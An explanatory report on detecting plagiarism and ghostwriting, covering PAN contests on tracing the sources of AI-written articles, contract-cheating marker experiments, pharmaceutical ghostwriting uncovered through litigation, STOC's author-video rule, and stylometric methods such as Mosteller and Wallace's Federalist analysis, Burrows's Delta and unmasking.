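No program did well on both sets. The old word-overlap program had the highest plagdet on the old data and the lowest on the new data. Two of the teams' programs found almost nothing in the old data but found between a third and two thirds of the plagiarism in the new data.

Linq scored low on the old data for a different reason. It reported each case of plagiarism in about eight pieces, which reduced its plagdet to 0.17. Greiner-Petter and colleagues had set it up to compare whole paragraphs, which they note didn't suit the older data. Linq still found more of the plagiarism than the word-overlap program did, and its F1 was slightly higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.52. Its ability to recognise reworded text therefore carried over better than the plagdet score suggests.

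### Papers assembled from several sources

For 2026, the organisers changed the task to identifying which papers an entirely AI-written article came from. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of PAN 2026* that the 2025 version was unrealistic because it inserted reworded paragraphs into an otherwise genuine paper. Simple embedding methods could also find these paragraphs fairly easily. And when a model rewords text heavily, marking exactly where a borrowed passage begins and ends becomes less useful.

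*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to identify the sources of articles generated by a model. The model merged two papers into one article, then usually merged in a third and sometimes a fourth. Other models scored the drafts, and GPT-5.4 selected 200 that read coherently but still contained traces of their sources. Contestants' programs had to find those sources among 100,000 papers.

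The best team's program placed 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top hundred. For at least 95% of the articles, its first result was a true source. BM25, a standard word-matching formula that gives more weight to rare words, placed 58% in the top ten. Linq, the embedding model that had done best in 2025, placed 45% there.

Word matching had failed in 2025 because the program looked for sequences of words, which rewording breaks up. BM25 ignores word order. When a model rewrites a physics paper, the names of the particles and methods have to stay, and a paper contains enough of these to identify its sources. The winning team combined BM25 with embeddings and searched with one sentence at a time, which worked better than using longer passages.

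These results probably overstate how well the programs would do against a real plagiarist, who has no reason to keep traceable material. The organisers made a second set of 543 articles without that selection step by giving a model three papers and asking for a new one. The best program they could run on this set placed 80% of the sources in the top ten, but the set contained more articles than the first on which every program did badly. The winning team had not supplied its code, so nobody knows how its program would have done.

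For some of these articles, the right answer is unclear. Even the main set contained an article about digital health tools whose listed sources were about turning stories into videos and a type of image-recognition model. No program found that article's sources, and the organisers concluded that the model had made the article up. They kept the second set out of the official ranking because they weren't sure that all its articles reused enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

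The original plan was to include genuine papers, for which the correct answer would be that no source exists. But all 200 articles in the final test had sources, so the results don't show how often the programs would wrongly flag a genuine paper.

### Does the source help to predict the text?

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, tried to separate copying from similarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word of a text. Their method measures how much more probable the suspicious text becomes when the model has first read the possible source:

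gain = log p(text given source) − log p(text)

If a text borrows from a source, the source should make many of the text's words easier to predict. To test this, the researchers took 300 pairs from the 2025 data and replaced varying amounts of the source material with unrelated news. The gain in predictability rose with the amount of true source they kept for plagiarised passages, but stayed close to zero for new ones.

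On 6,791 pairs of papers from the 2025 task, the method had an F1 of 0.94. That score is high partly because 70% of the pairs contained plagiarism, so flagging every pair would have given an F1 of 0.83. The method wrongly flagged about 20% of the innocent pairs. At that rate, if only 5% of pairs contained plagiarism, about four out of five flags would be wrong.

Guo and colleagues also tested pairs of news articles about the same event. BM25 flagged 71% of them, and a method based on shared four-word sequences flagged 32%. The simplest version of their own method, which averages the gain over all the words, flagged 63%. A version that used the distribution of the gains, trained on 6,400 other news pairs, flagged only two of 1,600. But the F1 of 0.94 came from the simple version, so the two results belong to different programs. Some of the articles may have reused the same agency report, in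 which case flagging them would have been correct.

### Borrowed ideas

A plagiarist can also take an idea and describe it in entirely new words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for this in 50 AI-written research documents. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of them, all proposals on topics the experts knew well, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The other 14 were proposals and papers that two earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do.

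The experts scored each document from 1 for completely original to 5 for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A 4 meant that the document took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm it, who did so for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Another six scored 4 or 5, but the authors couldn't be reached. Including these raises the figure to 36%.

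One of the published proposals described a "resonance graph" for estimating how uncertain a language model is. An existing paper had described the same method but called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix. Experts in the earlier project reviewed the AI-written proposals and didn't notice this one's source. On average, they rated the AI-written proposals more novel than proposals by people. They were judging novelty and feasibility, and nobody had told them to look for a source.

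Telling experts to presume plagiarism can also lead them to overestimate it. In four cases, the researchers whose earlier paper had supposedly been copied lowered the score by at least two points. The 24% figure reflects those corrections, but the experts did not examine any human-written proposals in the same way. The study therefore shows that the borrowing happened, but not that models borrow more than researchers do.

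The systems that wrote these documents had built-in plagiarism checks. A model searched a database of papers, compared the closest ones with the proposal, and discarded the proposal if they were too similar. These checks removed only about 1% of proposals, and every document with a score of 5 had passed them. Turnitin found the source of none of the confirmed cases, and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, found the source of one.

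Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers to see where the checks failed. A model given both the disguised version and the original recognised the plagiarism in 89% of cases. When models had to search for the original themselves, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o, so most of the difficulty was in finding the source.

The 89% needs some caution because every pair in this test was plagiarised, so a model that always answered "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. When Guo and colleagues prompted a small Llama model to judge pairs of papers, it almost did that, flagging more than 99% of the pairs that weren't plagiarised. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are much stronger, but Gupta and Pruthi's figures don't include a false positive rate for them.

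### Does text matching deter copying?

Universities hoped that students would copy less if they knew a program would check their work, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In *Actions Do Speak Louder than Words*, Braumoeller and Gaines (2001) found that strongly worded warnings had no visible effect on political science students, but that telling them about the software in advance was a strong deterrent. In *Does the Adoption of Plagiarism-Detection Software in Higher Education Reduce Plagiarism?*, Youmans (2011) told a random half of the students in two classes that software would check their papers, and those students plagiarised as much as the others.

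Education may reduce plagiarism without increasing the fear of detection. In *Rational Ignorance in Education* (2012), Dee and Jacob gave a random group of students a short online tutorial about plagiarism, which substantially reduced it. A follow-up survey suggested that the students had learned what counts as plagiarism but did not think they were more likely to be caught than before.

It is also hard to tell from the software's results whether students have stopped cheating. The number of matches falls when students write their own work, but also when they disguise their copying better or pay someone to write an essay, which leaves no source to match.

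### Discovery years later

Copied text can remain in a library until someone finds the source. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, later Germany's defence minister, received a doctorate in law from the University of Bayreuth in 2007. In February 2011 Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor in Bremen, was preparing a review of the published thesis when he put some of its phrases into a search engine and found that they came from other people's work. After newspapers reported this, volunteers set up GuttenPlag Wiki to search the rest, and eventually found passages copied from 135 sources on 371 of 393 pages. The university withdrew the doctorate within days of the first reports, and Guttenberg resigned on 1 March.

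Other volunteers then started VroniPlag Wiki, which has documented plagiarism in more than 200 theses, including several by politicians. Contributors post each suspicious passage next to its source, with the shared words highlighted, and a second contributor checks the comparison. The volunteers choose which theses to examine, so their count doesn't measure how common plagiarism is.

Copied text gets easier to catch over time, because search engines and digital libraries keep growing and the author can't go back and disguise the copying in a printed thesis. Someone who copied from an obscure book in 1990 had to worry only about examiners who might have read it, but the book may since have become searchable online.

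The volunteers also didn't need to know more than the person they were checking. Guttenberg's thesis compared the constitutional development of the United States and the European Union, and examiners who were experts in the field gave it the highest mark. Its opening came from a newspaper article by the political scientist Barbara Zehnpfennig. Anyone who could read German could put the two texts side by side and see that they matched.

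## How has ghostwritten work been caught?

When a student pays someone to write a new essay, there is no original for a search engine to find. A lecturer who suspects this can study the essay, compare it with the student's earlier work, or look for evidence of where it came from. Experiments show that lecturers who are told to look for bought essays catch a good share of them but also accuse many innocent students. Evidence of where an essay came from can be much more conclusive, but lecturers often can't get it.

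### Markers who were not looking

For *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?* (2016), Lines bought 26 history essays from 13 websites, one undergraduate and one master's essay from each. Three academics graded them as student work and did not suspect they had been bought. According to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016), 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and seven of the 13 master's essays passed. One essay at each level received a high distinction, the top grade. Turnitin found copied material in only three of the 26. Lines concluded that academics can hardly ever detect this kind of cheating if students take precautions.

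For *Contract cheating in UK higher education* (2018), Medway, Roper and Gillooly bought two essays about branding, for £250 and £370.50. Ten academics who taught the subject at different universities graded both essays, and none detected that the essays had been bought. The average marks were 60.3 and 59.5, around the British boundary between a lower and an upper second-class grade. The largest single match found by the plagiarism checker Turnitin was 3% of one essay and 2% of the other.

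The two studies show that bought essays can get through ordinary marking. They don't show that graders have a sensitivity of 0%, because nobody asked the graders who had written the essays. Medway and colleagues asked for a mark and for comments on the strongest and weakest aspects, so a grader with a vague doubt had no obvious place to record it. The graders also knew they were taking part in research and had never met the supposed student.

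The marks in the second study also suggest that a sudden improvement in a student's grades is weak evidence of cheating. The ten academics' marks ranged from 40 to 75 for the first essay and from 50 to 85 for the second. If lecturers disagree this much about a single essay, a student's marks can rise by ten points just because a different lecturer graded the work.

### Markers who were told to look

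*Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) reports two experiments in which markers knew that some of the work was bought. In the first, a pilot, seven experienced markers each judged the same 20 psychology assignments, 14 written by students and six bought by the researchers. The markers identified 62% of the bought assignments and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones.

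The second experiment used 15 markers from psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. Each judged 20 assignments from their own subject, again including six bought ones. They found 58% of the bought work but wrongly flagged 17% of the rest.

These numbers are quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the pilot's sensitivity, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 46% to 76%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because that is about the interval that 42 independent decisions would give, and these 42 decisions concerned only six bought assignments. One unusually obvious assignment could have added up to seven detections. In the second experiment, the interval for the false positive rate runs from 12% to 23%.

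CRADLE's *Don't believe Good Morning America* criticises a smaller test, run by the American television programme. (CRADLE is the research centre at Deakin University in Australia where Dawson and Sutherland-Smith work.) Four former admissions officers read five college application essays, one of them bought, and none picked the bought one. If the four had guessed at random, there would have been a 41% chance of them all being wrong, so the result is only weak evidence that they did worse than guessing. It does suggest that they did worse than Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's markers, because four people who each had a 58% chance of finding the essay would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Application essays may also be harder to judge, because they don't answer a set question on a subject the reader teaches.

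### Training on the hardest cases

After the first round of the second experiment, the markers attended a three-hour workshop. For each subject, the researchers had picked four assignments that had caused the most mistakes, including at least one bought and one genuine. The markers spent 20 minutes on each, arguing about whether it was bought and then learning the answer. They wrote down possible warning signs as they went and spent the last hour agreeing on a list.

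They then judged 20 new assignments. They identified 82% of the bought ones, up from 58%, which was a statistically significant improvement. Their false positive rate fell from 17% to 13%, but this change was not statistically significant.

No comparison group judged both batches without attending the workshop, so practice or an easier second batch could explain some of the improvement. The only two markers in marketing also accounted for eight of the experiment's 22 extra detections. Between them, they went from finding four of 12 bought assignments to finding all 12. Without marketing, sensitivity rose from about 62% to 79%, which is still a large improvement.

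If the workshop did help, the feedback may have been an important reason. In ordinary marking, lecturers seldom find out for certain whether their suspicions about an essay were right, and they never find out about the bought essays they didn't suspect. Years of marking can therefore give them very little practice at detecting ghostwriting. The researchers could give immediate feedback only because they had bought the essays themselves.

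Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish their views on how to recognise bought work, partly because the markers' lists varied a lot between subjects and partly because essay-writing companies could use the information to improve their products.

### How many accusations would be right?

In the second experiment, 59% of the untrained markers' accusations were correct. This positive predictive value (PPV) holds only at the experiment's base rate of 30%. The table also shows what the PPV would be at a base rate of 5%.

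| Markers | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV at 30% | PPV at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 62% | 4% | 87% | 45% |
| Second experiment, before the workshop | 58% | 17% | 59% | 15% |
| Second experiment, after the workshop | 82% | 13% | 73% | 25% |

If 5% of assignments were bought, about 85% of accusations by the untrained markers in the second experiment would be wrong. Training would reduce this to 75%. The pilot markers found fewer bought assignments than the trained markers, but their accusations would be more reliable because they accused so few innocent students. The pilot's false positive rate of 4% was significantly lower than the untrained markers' 17% in the second experiment. Nobody knows why, so a university would have trouble predicting which rate its own staff would be closer to.

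The true rate of ghostwriting is hard to establish. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith cite a review of surveys in which 15.7% of students since 2014 admitted to paying for work. HR Career's *Cheating seen higher than ever* reports earlier estimates that between 2% and 3.5% of students used other people's assignments. QAA's *Contracting to Cheat in Higher Education*, guidance from Britain's university standards agency, describes the practice as widespread but states that nobody can say how many students do it.

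Even an accurate survey of how many students buy work would not show how many assignments are bought, since most students who have bought an essay probably wrote most of their other work themselves. If 15.7% of students each bought one in ten of their assignments, only about 1.6% of assignments would be bought, and only about one in 20 of the untrained markers' accusations would be right.

Lecturers report catching few cases compared with the numbers in the surveys. In an Australian survey that Dawson and Sutherland-Smith describe, two thirds of 916 academic staff had suspected contract cheating at least once, and slightly under 40% had suspected it five times or more. Most academics teach hundreds of students over a career. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith infer that most contract cheating goes undetected, which seems likely, although some suspicions will have been wrong and the staff who answered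 may have been unusually interested in the subject.

### Did the markers know more than the ghostwriters?

The typical marker in the second experiment was studying for a doctorate in the subject and had marked work on the same course for several semesters. The bought assignments were for undergraduates, and some were only 750 words long. CRADLE describes the work its researchers bought as very low quality overall. These experiments therefore mostly tested markers who knew more about the subject than the ghostwriter did, or at least more than the ghostwriter showed.

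Lines was more impressed by the essays she bought, but only eight of the 26 earned more than a bare pass. Times Higher Education reports that some contained odd synonyms, apparently chosen to avoid matches in Turnitin, and that some used American English in work meant for an Australian university. Medway and colleagues' graders complained that one of the branding essays didn't directly answer the question. Reusing general material saves a ghostwriter time, but a lecturer who set the question is well placed to notice it.

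If markers recognised the bought work by mistakes like these, they would do worse against a ghostwriter who took more care or knew the subject better. The sensitivities of 58% and 82% are therefore weak evidence of how well a checker would do against a more capable writer, though they show that skilled readers can often recognise hurried commercial work when they are looking for it.

### Comparing an essay with the student's earlier work

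A good essay can still differ from everything else its supposed author has written. Turnitin built a program, Authorship Investigate, that compares a submission with the student's previous work. *Can Software Improve Marker Accuracy at Detecting Contract Cheating?* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2020) tested an early version with 24 experienced markers. Each marker judged 20 assignments, six of them bought, then read the program's reports and could revise their decisions. The share of bought assignments they caught rose from 48% to 59%, and the false positive rate did not change significantly.

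That gain is modest, and with the software these markers did about as well as the untrained markers in the earlier experiment had done without it. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look, because no group reconsidered its decisions without a report.

In Denmark, Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools*, developed a program that makes the decision by itself. They had 131,095 essays by 10,095 students from the company behind the country's largest learning management system. They trained a neural network on pairs of essays, some by the same student and some by different students. The network reads both essays character by character, turns each into a list of numbers, and uses the differences between the lists to give a similarity score from 0 to 1. (The next section explains how writing style can identify an author.)

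To check a new essay, the program compares it with each of the student's earlier ones and combines the scores. Students' writing changes as they grow up, so recent essays count for more. The weight of an earlier essay is

e^(−0.1 × age in months)

so a year-old essay counts about 30% as much as a new one. The program accuses the student if the combined score falls below a threshold.

Stavngaard and colleagues tested the program on 3,688 students whose essays had not been used to train it. For each student, the program classified the student's latest essay and a random essay by somebody else. It classified 87.5% of the essays correctly, with an AUROC of 0.947, and caught 89.6% of the essays by somebody else.

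They also report a "false accusation rate" of 14.1%, which is the share of accusations that were wrong when half of the essays came from somebody else, or one minus the PPV at a base rate of 50%. The false positive rate is about 15%. At a base rate of 5%, only about a quarter of the program's accusations would be right, about the same as for the trained markers. A stricter threshold lowered the false positive rate to about 10% and the sensitivity to 82.5%, so about 31% of accusations would be right at the same base rate. Stavngaard and colleagues recommend using the program only to alert a teacher, who should make the final decision.

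None of the essays in the test was known to be ghostwritten. Intagliata said in the Scientific American podcast *High School Cheaters Nabbed by Neural Network* that the program could pinpoint a cheated essay nearly 90% of the time, but the essays it recognised were by other students. A professional adult's writing might be easier to tell apart from a particular teenager's than another teenager's is, or harder if the ghostwriter had read the client's earlier essays and imitated them. *Investigating Writing Style Development in High School* (2019), which builds on the same methods, notes that real ghostwritten samples are extremely difficult to obtain.

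Without confirmed cases, researchers also can't run a realistic test on these data. Suppose that ghostwriters wrote 3% of the essays in the Danish collection. A test with a realistic base rate would add another 3% from other students to stand in for ghostwritten work, and count everything else as honest. A perfect detector would flag both the added essays and the ghostwritten ones, so the test would count about half of its correct flags as false accusations.

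The comparison also assumes that the student wrote the earlier essays. A student who has used the same ghostwriter since the first term will have submitted essays in a consistent style, and may come under suspicion only after writing one without help.

### Ghostwriting in medical journals

The medical cases came to light through litigation. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) describes how the drug company Wyeth promoted its hormone therapies for menopause through articles that another company, DesignWrite, had drafted. More than 14,000 people had sued Wyeth over breast cancers they developed while taking one of these drugs, Prempro. The journal PLoS Medicine and The New York Times persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents from the case. Fugh-Berman had already seen them as a paid expert witness.

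The documents showed that DesignWrite wrote a first draft, sent it to Wyeth, and revised it to include the company's comments. The academic who would be named as the author received the draft only after these revisions. DesignWrite then added any changes the academic wanted and helped to submit the article to a journal. It charged Wyeth $20,000 for a review article, and later $25,000. Some academics simply approved the text, while others insisted on contributing. One wrote back to check whether she would be more of an editor than the main writer.

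Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications about Wyeth's hormone products. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that documents revealed ghostwriting for 18 medical journals. Those journals' editors and reviewers knew the subject well and had read the articles closely. *Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, notes that readers assume the academics named on a paper did the work and wrote it up themselves.

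A ghostwritten article under an expert's name didn't look suspicious, because the expert could plausibly have written it. Its individual sentences could also be hard to fault. For example, a 1998 article concluded that the data "fail to provide definitive evidence" that hormone therapy increases breast cancer. The bias lay partly in which subjects the articles covered and how many there were. Wyeth's managers had asked for at least one positive publication a month, which nobody could have learned from reading a single article. In another case, the marketing team wanted certain results left out of the main report of a trial because they would have made the paper useless for promotion, and a reviewer can't easily notice such an omission.

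Lawsuits against Merck over its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, gave researchers access to a similar collection of company documents, most of them from 1996 to 2004. People had long suspected that drug companies wrote articles and recruited academics to sign them, but had little documentation of it before these records became available.

Reading those records took much less medical knowledge than reviewing the articles did. An email in which a company discusses whom to recruit as the author of a finished draft settles who wrote it. But the Wyeth documents were obtained only through lawsuits by thousands of patients, and the earliest articles were more than ten years old when the documents became public in 2009. Companies that nobody sued never had to open their files, so we can't estimate from these cases how common ghostwriting was.

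Doctors had evidence that the articles' main claims about hormone therapy were wrong well before they knew who had written them. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found that hormone therapy did not prevent heart disease and increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke. The trial tested the drug itself, so its results didn't depend on who had written the articles.

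### Files, drafts and edit logs

Universities can examine the work a student hands in, though they usually can't obtain an essay company's correspondence. TEQSA's *Detection*, guidance from the Australian university regulator, suggests checking the file's metadata. It may name an author other than the student, or show a spell-checker set to Indian English in an essay for an Australian course. Other signs are hidden text boxes and a reflection on a class that doesn't match what happened in the class. Some of the files Lines purchased listed the ghostwriter as the author in their metadata.

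The regulator's standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning that the student more probably than not submitted someone else's work. If 5% of essays are bought, a suspicion from one of the untrained markers raises the probability to only about 15%. To bring this above 50%, the remaining evidence must be between five and six times as likely if the student bought the essay as if the student wrote it. A ghostwriter's name in the file could easily be that strong, but an unusual spell-checker setting might not be, because an honest student may have borrowed a computer or bought one in India. TEQSA says that the university must show students the evidence and consider their reply, which can reveal innocent explanations like these.

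Metadata mostly catches careless people, since anyone who knows about it can delete it in seconds. Students' requests for ghostwriters have also become harder to find. The first research on contract cheating, in 2006, examined a website where students publicly invited bids to do their work. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith note that the sales have since moved to private websites that promise anonymity.

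A university can also require drafts, or have students write in a program that records every edit. An essay written over two weeks, with deletions and abandoned paragraphs, leaves a very different log from one pasted in all at once. But a student can retype a bought essay slowly, and a ghostwriter can supply drafts. Essay companies already sell reassuring documents with their work. One of the essays Medway and colleagues bought came with a plagiarism report showing 6% similarity, while Turnitin found 14%. And an honest student who wrote on paper or lost a file may have no record to show.

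Evidence tends to be more reliable when people didn't produce it to convince an investigator. Wyeth's staff wrote emails to get articles published, so the emails described what the staff were doing. A student who knows that a lecturer will inspect the edit log, however, has a reason to make it look genuine.

### Oral examinations

Someone who has written an essay should be able to explain why it uses a particular source, or what would change if one of its assumptions were false. Lines and Medway et al. both recommend making students discuss their work in person, though neither study tested how well this detects ghostwriting. An examiner can ask questions the student didn't expect, so a polished text doesn't help much.

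An oral examination measures understanding, so a student who has carefully studied a bought essay may pass. Nerves may also cause a student who wrote the essay honestly to freeze. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith suggest interviews for suspected cases, but worry about the practical difficulties and the effect on students who speak English as an additional language.

Time is a serious obstacle to interviewing every student. The courses in the second experiment had at least 400 students each, so 15-minute interviews would take at least 100 hours per assignment. Markers could instead choose whom to interview. If 20 of 400 essays were bought, untrained markers would flag about 76 students, including about 12 of the buyers. Interviewing those 76 would take 19 hours but would miss the other eight or so buyers.

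An oral examination can expose ghostwriting because the student usually knows less about the work than the ghostwriter does. It would not work if the ghostwriter could take the examination. An overseer who questions an AI model about its own output faces this problem, because the model wrote the output.

### Explaining a paper on video

In 2026, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced a version of the oral examination. Every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting must come with a video in which at least one author explains the work. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding those problems or the field. The organisers worry about talks at which the speaker can't answer basic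 questions.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video on the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare slides and edit the recording, but a human author must appear in the video and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but if the talk is poor, they may reject the paper without considering its technical merits.

Under this rule, STOC checks whether authors understand their paper instead of whether a model wrote it. Authors may use AI as long as they disclose any substantial use. The written paper must contain every proof, and authors may not use the video to fix an error or add a missing step. The video doesn't show that the paper is correct, so reviewers still have to check the mathematics, and they may also use AI to do so.

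A recording is a weaker test than a live examination because nobody can interrupt the speaker. An author could rehearse a model-written script until it sounds natural and keep the best take. A convincing half-hour of technical material takes some effort, and the author may learn a good deal about the proof while preparing it. That would serve the organisers' aim of having speakers who understand their results, but the recording would not show that the author had understood the proof before a model explained it.

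Other rules put the authors' reputations at stake. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 830 hours, or roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. The organisers call the rules an experiment, and STOC will not tell authors its decisions until 1 February 2027.

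## Can an author be recognised from style alone?

A ghostwriter can adopt a client's opinions and subject, but still puts sentences together in habitual ways. *Stylometry* is the measurement of writing style, mostly to identify authors. It works very well when a checker has plenty of writing by two candidates and knows that one of them wrote the disputed text. It works less well when the text is short, the author could be anyone, or the samples are a different kind of writing from the disputed text. Language models can now identify who wrote some short texts without a list of candidates. They mostly succeed with authors covered in their training data, and they use subject matter as well as style.

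### Why small words identify authors

Distinctive vocabulary is often poor evidence of authorship because it depends on the subject. Anyone who writes about an army will use the word "war" a lot. Stylometry has relied mainly on *function words* such as "the", "of", "and" and "by", which hold sentences together and reveal little about the subject. In *Authorship Attribution in Law Enforcement Scenarios*, the transcript of a 2007 talk, Koppel, Schler and Messeri describe the ideal feature as one that stays constant within an author's work but varies between authors.

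Function words come close to this ideal. A writer uses "of" dozens of times in a few pages, so a checker can measure its rate fairly precisely, whereas a rare word may not appear in the disputed text at all. The rate also stays much the same when the writer changes topic. Writers hardly notice these words, so someone imitating a colleague might copy his arguments and favourite phrases but would struggle to track how often he writes "by" or "to". Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, finds it striking that researchers still gave this explanation more than forty years after the study that made function words popular.

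### The disputed Federalist papers

That study concerned 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the name "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree that Hamilton wrote 43, Madison 14 and Jay five, and that Hamilton and Madison shared three. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison conflicted over who wrote the other 12.

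Hamilton and Madison wrote so similarly that their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, therefore looked for differences in individual words, narrowing 165 candidate words to 30. The best single word for telling the two men apart was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

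To turn a count into evidence, they asked how probable it would be for each author. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens. If an author uses a word λ times on average in a text of a certain length, the probability of seeing it exactly x times is

P(x) = e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

In a 2,000-word essay, Hamilton would use "upon" six times on average and Madison a third of a time. The probability that the word never appears is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−1/3), or about 72%, for Madison. An essay without "upon" is therefore about 290 times as probable if Madison wrote it. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds in the same way as a flag from a plagiarism detector:

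final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

Other words add evidence. In a simplified example, Mosteller and Wallace suppose that Hamilton uses "also" once per four thousand words and Madison once per two thousand. If "also" appears four times in the same 2,000-word essay, that favours Madison by about 10 to 1. If the two words vary independently, their ratios multiply to about 2,800 to 1. A historian who began 99.9% sure that Hamilton was the author would now favour Madison by about 3 to 1.

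These odds are too high, because a writer's rates vary from one essay to the next more than the Poisson distribution allows. Mosteller and Wallace also used the negative binomial distribution, which accounts for this variation. For one of Hamilton's known essays, this reduced the odds by a factor of 22,000. They reduced the odds further because words are not quite independent and their estimates of the rates were imperfect.

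Even after these reductions, the odds favoured Madison for each of the 12 papers. They were lowest for No. 55, at 80 to 1, and No. 56, at 800 to 1, and much higher for the other ten. Mosteller and Wallace warned against taking enormous odds literally, since their model left out possibilities such as a calculation error, or Madison heavily revising drafts by Hamilton. They thought the second unlikely, because Madison would have had to revise extensively to make the use of so many small words match his own habits.

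The method put all 98 papers of known authorship on the correct side, but Mosteller and Wallace had estimated the authors' rates from those same papers. A simpler method in the same study gives a fairer test. They chose and weighted 20 words using half of the known papers, then applied them to the other half. The method separated all 48 correctly, though the distance between the two authors shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. The words they had suspected of depending on topic lost most of their power to distinguish the authors. The simpler method also put No. 55 slightly on Hamilton's side, so the attribution of that paper is less secure than those of the other 11.

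Small changes by an editor can also affect the odds. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that the book edition, which Mosteller and Wallace mostly used, left out. Restoring it reduced the odds for Madison about sixteenfold, although they were still in the millions before the other adjustments.

### Burrows's Delta

Mosteller and Wallace needed a careful statistical model for each word. In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a much simpler measure called Delta, which has become a standard tool. It compares the rates of the most frequent words in two texts, after standardising each rate so that very common words don't dominate. If f is a word's rate in a text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its rate across a collection of texts, then the standardised rate is

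z = (f − μ) / σ

Delta is the mean absolute difference between the standardised rates in the disputed text D and in a candidate's writing A, over n words:

Delta = (|z₁(D) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(D) − zₙ(A)|) / n

The mean μ cancels out, so each term is the difference between the two rates divided by the standard deviation. The table gives an invented example with three words, though in practice researchers use a hundred or more. The rates are per thousand words.

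| | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| of | 5 | 25 | 27.5 | 35 |
| to | 4 | 25 | 27 | 21 |
| Delta from the disputed text | | | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For author A, each word's frequency differs by half a standard deviation, so Delta is 0.5. For author B, the differences are 1.5, 2 and 1, so Delta is their mean, 1.5. The method attributes the text to A, the closer candidate.

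Choosing among candidates in this way is called *authorship attribution*. Koppel, Schler and Argamon (2013) report in *Authorship Attribution* that it is close to 100% accurate when there are two candidates and plenty of text by each. They also tried harder problems, such as telling apart emails from two of their own accounts (some only one word long), matching 500-word passages to nine literary authors, and matching posts to 20 bloggers. The best methods were right about 80% of the time or more on each.

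### Was it this author or somebody else?

Delta always produces a closest candidate, even if none of the candidates wrote the text. A lecturer who suspects a student of buying an essay usually has no list of possible ghostwriters and wants to know only whether the student wrote it. Her problem is *authorship verification*, which means deciding whether two texts, or a text and a body of work, have the same author.

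Verifying that Shakespeare wrote a play is harder than deciding whether he or Marlowe wrote it. A program can learn how two known authors differ, but for verification it would need to know how Shakespeare differs from everyone who might have written the play. Authors also change their own style between works, so the program has to tell that variation apart from the difference between two people.

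*Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007) illustrates the second problem with Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The House of the Seven Gables*. A program using the 250 most frequent words could tell passages of the novel from passages by Herman Melville or James Fenimore Cooper with over 98% accuracy. It could tell them from Hawthorne's own earlier novel, *The Scarlet Letter*, just as well. But only a few words accounted for the difference between the two Hawthorne novels. For example, "he" is more frequent in *The Scarlet Letter* and "she" in *The House of the Seven Gables*.

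Their method, *unmasking*, removes such words and measures what is left:

1. Cut the disputed book and the author's known work into pieces of at least 500 words.
2. Train a program to tell the two sets of pieces apart by their 250 most frequent words, and measure its accuracy on pieces it has not seen.
3. Remove the three words that most strongly indicate each side, six in total.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several times, recording how the accuracy falls.

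As the distinguishing words are removed, the program's accuracy falls slowly if two people wrote the books, because it finds other differences, but drops suddenly if one person wrote both, because only a few words set them apart. A second program, trained on books whose authors are known, learns to recognise the sudden drop.

Koppel and colleagues tested unmasking on 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors, comparing each book with each author's other work. The method correctly classified 19 of 20 same-author pairs and 181 of 189 different-author pairs. Two of its mistakes were to attribute Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to each of her sisters. It misclassified only 4% of the different-author pairs, but there were so many of these pairs that eight of its 27 "same author" results, about 30%, were wrong.

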